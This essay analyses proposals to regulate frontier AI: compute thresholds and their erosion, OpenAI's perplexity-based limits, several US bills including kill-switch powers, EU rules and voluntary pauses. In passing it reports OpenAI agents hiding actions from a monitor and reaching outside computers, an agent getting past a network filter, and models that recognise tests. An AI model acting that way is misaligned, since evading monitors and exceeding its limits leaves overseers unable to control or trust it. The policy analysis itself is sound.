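The American bill pauses work on systems above 10²⁵ and provides for adjusting that figure every year. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to trigger much milder rules. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. This part of the Act does not stop it from training a larger model.

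The table compares these limits with the training compute of some known models. Many companies no longer publish this number, so the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti: regulation begins |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: cap on further training of existing models |
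| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 8 × 10²³ | Llama 2 70B (2023) |
| **10²⁴** | **Prohibition in both treaty drafts** |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (2025) |
| **10²⁵** | **Pause in the US bill; presumption of systemic risk in the EU** |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, from xAI (2025) |

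Some strong models fall between the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. During the American pause, a company could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which solves difficult mathematical problems, as long as the model showed none of the precursor traits that the bill bans separately. The MIRI draft would ban the same training run. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the best models of 2025 as a buffer against better algorithms.

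### Why a fixed cap weakens

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a run of a given size after t years is worth g^t times as much compute at the original level of efficiency. To find out when a run at the 10²⁴ cap would match an earlier run of 2 × 10²⁵, roughly the size of GPT-4, one has to make up a factor of 20:

t = ln(20) / ln(g)

If training efficiency triples each year, then in about 2.7 years a legal model could do what once took 20 times as much compute. With a sixfold gain each year, it would take about 1.7 years.

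The lower thresholds weaken too. The next table also shows when a training run at MIRI's monitoring threshold would produce a model as capable as an earlier run at the prohibition threshold, and how low the 10²⁴ cap would have to be after five years to hold capability constant.

| Efficiency gain per year | 10²⁴ matches an earlier 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²² matches an earlier 10²⁴ | Equivalent cap after five years |
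|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.6 years | 8.7 years | 7 × 10²² |
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

At the middle rate, within about four years anyone could, without approval, match a model that is now illegal. Governments could lower the limits, but each reduction would extend the ban to smaller companies and eventually universities. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

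The procedure for lowering a limit therefore matters as much as the starting number. Miotti's treaty would have its members review the thresholds at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in urgent cases, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto. If they disagreed, the old threshold would stay in place and become less effective as dangerous systems came to need less compute.

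The US bill's annual adjustment could in principle keep up. If the figure fell each year to match a threefold gain, it would drop from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, close to MIRI's starting point. But companies would have to plan expensive data centres without knowing what they could legally train in them.

### How fast efficiency is rising

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That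 is a 2.8-fold gain a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 5.3, and is close to the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and did at least as well on many standard tests with about a sixth of the compute, so the compute needed also fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. But DeepSeek trained it partly on answers from one of its own reasoning models, so better algorithms do not explain the whole gain.

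All these estimates rely on data from before AI systems did much of the research, so the current rate may be higher. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wrote, in a personal capacity, that better compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The post, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not give a rate. The sixfold row in the table is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range, so it is best read as a plausible bad case.

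Progress can also come in sudden jumps that averages don't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues worry more about another such jump than about steady progress, because it might come with little warning.

### Whether progress would slow without large experiments

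The historical rates come from years when companies ran ever larger experiments, which a ban would end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, gives a reason to expect slower progress. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed. Together with improvements that other researchers had measured, these explained a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the usual estimate for that period is about 22,000-fold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with compute. If they are right, part of the apparent progress in algorithms is a benefit of scale, and it would stop growing once a cap held scale constant.

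The history of the transformer also supports the opposite view. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 1/400 of MIRI's monitoring threshold. A compute cap would not have prevented the discovery, but it might have hidden how valuable the discovery was, which researchers learned only by training much larger models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four leading laboratories to test whether extra research labour can replace compute. It can do so quite easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the best current models. The data support both versions, so a government that relies on a compute cap alone is betting that the second is correct. MIRI's draft avoids that bet by also restricting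 research on algorithms.

### What the count leaves out

The most obvious omission from a cap on training compute is the compute used at inference. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so working through a hard problem for 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. After about 70 million such problems, running the model has used as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ operations allowed for training it, and none of this counts towards the cap. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, and think that their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that this could change as developers gain more from inference.

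Reinforcement learning is a form of training that fits the 6ND formula badly. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. An inspector who counted only the tokens in the original text would miss this computation. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but their caps apply to each run separately, and runs below 10²² operations need no approval. A developer could improve an existing model through a long series of small runs, unless the authorities treated the series as one. The EU avoids this problem by counting cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

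Distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to deal with. In early 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Even if every example ran to 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on each three times, the extra training took less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is half of MIRI's monitoring threshold and a twentieth of its cap on further training. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has, so under a working ban it would help the followers more than the leaders, but it could still put near-frontier abilities into models that no threshold covers.

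### OpenAI's proposed limits

These gaps have renewed interest in measuring the model itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

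OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together these make 1/64, and the cube root of that, a kind of average, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4. The model is as uncertain as someone who has to choose among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.5. In general, for n tokens,

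perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Engineers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. Reducing the loss is the direct aim of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a sample of the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the average probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki associates each of these numerically small steps with abilities that nobody had predicted from the number. He expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70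 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

A perplexity limit, unlike a compute limit, does not need annual adjustment for better pretraining algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with a third of the operations, the company also reaches the perplexity limit with a third of the operations. This advantage matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics, and he doubts that progress on monitoring would keep up.

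Developers can also track a model's loss throughout training and forecast its final value. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 study that showed how regularly loss falls as compute grows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. But he is cautious about using loss as a limit, and says a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of this measure.

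### Why perplexity compares poorly between laboratories

Pachocki concedes that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures of text. A model trained mainly on computer code will predict code well and novels less well. He says that OpenAI's own GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on so little code that their scores on a sample of code are a poor guide to their general ability.

Comparing models is also difficult because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each needs 120 bits of information to correct its errors. If one company's method splits the passage into 60 tokens, its model has an average loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If the other company's method splits it into 40 longer tokens, the loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8. The second model looks much worse although it predicts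 the text just as well. Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same data with the same tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but not the differences in training data.

Even the comparison between OpenAI's own models is open to question. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because the test data come from OpenAI's private code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch.

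An independent body could keep a secret sample of text and test every company's models on it. If the sample were published, developers could train on it, which would lower a model's perplexity without making it more capable in general. Pachocki believes that companies can find a fair method if they commit to openness, but he has not proposed one.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Reasoning through a problem step by step makes a model far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged, as Pachocki acknowledges. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's curve, despite almost three years of progress between them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's improvement between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of those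 improvements. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone, and OpenAI does propose to combine it with other evaluations. Those evaluations would have to cope with models that recognise a test and behave differently.

It is also difficult to decide how far apart the limits should be. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow a larger gain at each step.

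### What OpenAI leaves open

OpenAI has not named the perplexity at which the first limit would apply or explained how to convert perplexity into a distance from human ability. Pachocki's essay gives a range of 0.68 to 0.70 only as a forecast of where new abilities may appear. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse at this than even fairly small models. A limit relative to people would therefore have to depend mostly on the other evaluations, which OpenAI has not specified.

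The condition for crossing the first limit is slightly clearer, and would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They often do this now by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki suggests that a successor to this method could be the milestone. He does not say how well it would have to work or who would judge. InfoCom adds that OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play. Without an enforcer, each company would have to trust its rivals, as with the pause letter of 2023. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September as a reason for common standards.

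A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei (2026) called for legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under one of his proposals, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable successor, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. An inspector could check a date without measuring intelligence, though the law would still have to define a frontier model and what counts as help. Amodei also wants to block companies from training more capable systems until they meet matching safety standards, which would require a measure of capability, as OpenAI's proposal does. He still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. At the same time, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier models.

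## Rules for the companies that build and run advanced AI

A government has to enforce any limit on advanced AI by giving orders to companies. The proposals differ mainly in when officials can intervene. The strictest require a company to get approval before it trains a model. Others let officials act only when a model is about to go on sale or has already done something dangerous, and the mildest leave every decision to the company.

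### A federal licence for advanced AI

After an initial pause, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to have a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. National banks in the United States already need a similar charter from a federal office, which sends examiners to inspect them.

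A company about to start a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the bill's limit, would have to call it off when the bill became law, because the pause takes effect immediately. As Stan describes it, the pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. "Fully staffed" is an awkward condition because every large agency has vacancies, and a court might have to decide how many are too many. The company could easily wait two years, even under an administration that supported the law. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. Federal agencies often need at least another year to write a major rule.

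When the pause ends, the company needs a charter and has to submit a plan for the training run. It also needs final approval before it releases the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The plan can describe the size of the run, the training data and the security of the site, but not what the finished model will be able to do, so officials would have to judge the project mainly by its scale and the company's precautions. Training would take about a month on 100,000 H100s, but the review could take much longer. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in a comparable way, aims to decide on an ordinary new drug within ten months of accepting the application.

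The department would monitor the model throughout. If the model showed a precursor trait, the company could not legally keep the model in that form, and the department would supervise the trait's removal. Roll Call's list of these traits includes the capacity to deceive humans, which testers might find in almost any model that can write a convincing lie. A model without such traits would go forward for final approval. That approval concerns public release, so the company might be free to use the model in its own research while it waited, unless the department's rules prohibited this.

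A company that went ahead without permission could be dissolved, and its staff could be imprisoned for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and would also impose them for attempts to evade the rules. Their summary lists no lesser penalty for companies, which could make the law harder to enforce. Few officials would dissolve Google over an inaccurate training plan, because billions of people use its search engine and email. Suspending a company's AI charter would be a more credible threat, since it would stop the AI work without shutting down the rest of the business.

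A Senate bill proposed earlier, in 2025, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would intervene at a later stage, requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Even some groups that fear superintelligence prefer a less restrictive approach than the Sanders bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the Sanders bill's sponsors deserved credit but that a more measured approach was necessary.

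### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed legislation would let companies train models without a licence but give the government the power to stop them. It would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally, and before they released it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The earlier assessments matter because a model can cause harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

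Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would then test the models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also try to breach the security protecting a company's model weights and research secrets. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block a model's training, internal use or release after a defined administrative process.

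The third principle would place outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Diario TI compares this to bank supervision. A resident evaluator can notice that engineers have skipped a safety test or that a new model is already writing code, which a visiting inspector may miss because they see what the company has prepared. The other principles depend on such knowledge, particularly the fourth, which limits how a company uses its own models.

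Under that principle, a much more capable new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every model has to wait W days before it helps to build the next one, a chain of models that improve their own successors can have at most

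365 / W

links a year. That is about six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would allow 26.

The limit would have little effect while each major model takes several months to build, but a large effect if AI cut that to weeks. It would not restrict how much better each model is than the last. Engineers could also keep using the previous model during the wait. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and the wait would change only which version of Claude writes it. A company might also avoid the wait by producing several slightly better models, none of which counted as "much more capable".

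Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond one of them until its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposes no values for the thresholds. This leaves open the most difficult decision, how much capability is too much for a given level of safety.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. Casar considers these proposals inadequate. He replied on social media that laws are better than blog posts and that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's system would still let a company build superintelligence if its safety measures kept up.

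### Audits and emergency orders

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. The bill would license the organisations that check developers, but not the developers, and would let the government stop a model only in an emergency.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A developer that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. A developer with more than $10 billion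 in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation and let it see unredacted records at any time. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

The standard for "good enough" is surprisingly permissive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer to reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or $10 billion in expected damage, would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. The law would therefore allow more danger from models that were expected to be more profitable. It also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms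 will let developers do more with less compute.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that same day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to cut off individual users, stop inference or shut a system down completely. The table compares the emergency orders in the two bills, using Trahan's summary and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

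| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them |
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident outside testing, such as a loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs $100 million |
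| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Possible order | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Stop inference, cut off users or shut the system down |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | No stated limit |
| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then the federal courts | Petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; federal appeals court within 60 days |
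| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day, with criminal penalties if wilful | $20 million a day |

The main difference is timing. The Secretary of Commerce could act before anyone was hurt but would need evidence of a very large danger. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act on a much smaller event, but only after it had happened.

The two triggers would apply differently to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the FRONTIER Act would apply only if officials could show that something much worse was about to happen. The Kill Switch Act covers models that hide their actions from a monitoring system, as OpenAI's agents tried to do, but it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of a test. The government could answer that the test ended when the models reached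 other people's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome is hard to predict.

The amount of compute needed to reach the $100 million trigger would rise as chips become cheaper, unless the department updated its definition, which the bill requires it to do every year. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two bills might also conflict if Congress passed both, because a federal official could restrict a model for an imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act.

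In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar emergency power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, his aim is to "halt a runaway system" before it can compromise critical national infrastructure. He stressed that the government would use the power only as a last resort. ControlAI supports both this amendment and Sobel's bill, but the amendment would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Its reach would also depend on where the system ran, because British officials would need American help to stop a model in Virginia, even if it was attacking British hospitals.

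### European and state law

The European Union can already take an AI model off its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding documents and testing models itself. If a developer has broken the rules, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require changes or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice.

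The news site Forkast (2026) reports that the Commission has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. If so, it has begun with the mildest of its powers. Even its strongest power would not stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there. The company would lose access to about 450 million people, which is a serious penalty unless it wants the model mainly for its own research.

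American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a related law, the RAISE Act. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in the weeks before the first draft of the FRONTIER Act appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Trahan's office describes all three as laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

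The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing their own new duties in these areas. Amodei opposes this. He wants federal law to set a minimum and most states to be free to go further, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Even without a single federal rule, the most demanding state often sets the standard for the whole country, because few companies would build a separate model for one state. This weakens the usual argument for a single federal rule, which is that a company cannot easily comply with 50 different ones.

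Disclosure laws are also limited in a more basic way, because they don't give the state power to stop a model. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. He expects that a company acting in bad faith could meet any reporting requirement without changing much. The public would still learn something from its reports.

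### Voluntary commitments and pauses

The Trump administration has relied mostly on voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to let the government examine the cyber capabilities of advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. In September the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. A bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would also rely on voluntary measures. It would have a federal standards agency publish optional guidelines for the safe use of AI agents,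 Common Dreams reports.

A company may pause training without legal pressure, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of the later-stage training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Six days later it began to release Astra. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also dropped the October release of an improved Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

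These pauses weaken a common argument against regulation, that advanced AI companies cannot stop. OpenAI stopped within days and gave up a major product launch. But OpenAI alone decided what justified stopping and when it was safe to continue. Both of its training pauses also came only after an incident.

By contrast, no security incident caused Anthropic's delay, according to comments by Amodei that Lotz reported. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the protection of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. It may extend the delay. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, that more than 100 others will follow, and that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Those fixes are the best evidence that the time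 was useful, though they also show that a company known for caution had many security problems.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His competitors did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

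Companies could try to solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. Rivals who jointly limit what they produce can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. In September, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Congress could exempt safety agreements, though officials would have to make sure companies did not use the exemption to fix prices.

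### Constitutional challenges in the United States

A company facing any of the stricter laws would probably challenge it in court. Judges have little experience with limits on AI development, so the arguments depend on older cases about software, breweries and land.

A developer could argue that a model is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. That argument is harder to make for model weights, because nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Courts also allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A cap on training compute fits this reasoning well because it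 applies regardless of what the model will say. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, giving considerable weight to national security.

Requiring approval before release is more vulnerable in court, because judges are very suspicious of laws that require official permission to publish, and a company that releases open weights could argue that it is publishing. The rule against models that can deceive humans has a related problem, because deception depends on the content of what a model writes. The government's best reply would be that it is licensing a dangerous product, as it does with medicines, and that the company remains free to publish its opinions and most of its research.

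The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A ban could greatly reduce the value of models and data centres worth billions of dollars, but a loss of value alone often does not entitle the owner to compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when the state prohibited alcohol. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it allowed Virginia to have cedar trees cut down without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that threatened apple orchards. Officials who destroyed a dangerous model could rely on *Miller*, but the government would probably have to pay if it kept the weights for its own use.

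The pause in the Sanders bill closely resembles the one in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which landowners around Lake Tahoe challenged a 32-month halt on building. The court held that a temporary halt was not automatically a taking, but suggested that judges should be sceptical of one lasting more than a year. A pause with no end date would be harder to defend. Congress could reduce the risk by setting a deadline for the department's rules. Even if a court ruled against the government on this point, the usual remedy would be compensation, so the ban could survive but cost the government much more.

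Another objection is that Congress would be handing its power to officials. Under the Constitution, Congress can let officials fill in the details of a law only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to set clear rules for safe AI is broad, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. Changing the compute limit every year would in effect change the definition of a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the court accepted a similar arrangement that let the Attorney General temporarily add to the list of illegal drugs.

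Recent court decisions have made judges less willing to accept an agency's own reading of its powers. This is a greater risk for regulators who stretch an old law to cover AI than for a department that Congress created to regulate it.

The Kill Switch Act's fines could be challenged for denying companies a jury trial. The Department of Homeland Security could impose fines of up to $20 million a day after a hearing it runs itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission had a right to a jury before they paid such penalties. The government would cite an older case that allowed fines without a jury under workplace safety law. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable to this objection because the Attorney General would enforce its penalties.

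### Incumbents and expertise

Some opponents think the companies want to be regulated. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Amodei's outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so his company would end up supervising its rivals.

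Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that start-ups would be exempt. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill covers only a handful of companies. Training costs mostly support his claim. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can also afford to write a safety report. The Sanders bill applies from a tenth of that compute, or about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The objection is therefore much stronger against the Sanders bill, whose charter would be a real barrier to new competitors.

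The FRONTIER Act also contains an answer to Hot Air. Verification organisations would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if they lost that independence. An auditor and the developer it audits could not have a financial interest in each other. A congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the system was working. But each developer would still choose and pay its own checker, as companies do with accountants, and a checker known to be strict might find few customers. A government agency could avoid this by assigning checkers to companies and paying the checkers from a common fee.

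Whoever checks the companies will depend on them for information. The companies' engineers know the models best, and few public agencies can match their salaries. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given embedded evaluators everything that employee-like access implies, partly to protect trade secrets. Le Pogam has nearly the opposite concern, that nobody will supervise the official who holds a kill switch. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better than the Kill Switch Act does, because its orders expire and the Secretary of Commerce has to justify them at a hearing.

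Companies in other industries also know more about their operations than governments do, but governments still inspect banks and nuclear plants. They often make the company prove that it is safe, so missing information counts against the company. Both the Sanders bill and Amodei's capability thresholds work this way. Under an emergency order, by contrast, officials have to find the danger themselves before they can act.

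### Moving abroad

A strict national law might drive companies to another country. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), critics made this argument against a different Sanders bill, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A ban would give companies a stronger reason to leave than a tax would, because they could pay a tax and continue operating at home.

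Companies that left the United States could still be subject to some American rules. The Sanders bill would require a charter to build or sell advanced AI in the United States, so a developer in Dubai would lose its American customers unless it followed American rules. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce, and the Kill Switch Act would allow investigations abroad where other laws permit them. These powers would be much less useful against a company that trains a model overseas and never sells it to Americans.

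Such a company could move its researchers in a week, but a large training run would still require tens of thousands of AI chips and a site with enough electricity to run them. The United States already restricts exports of the best chips.

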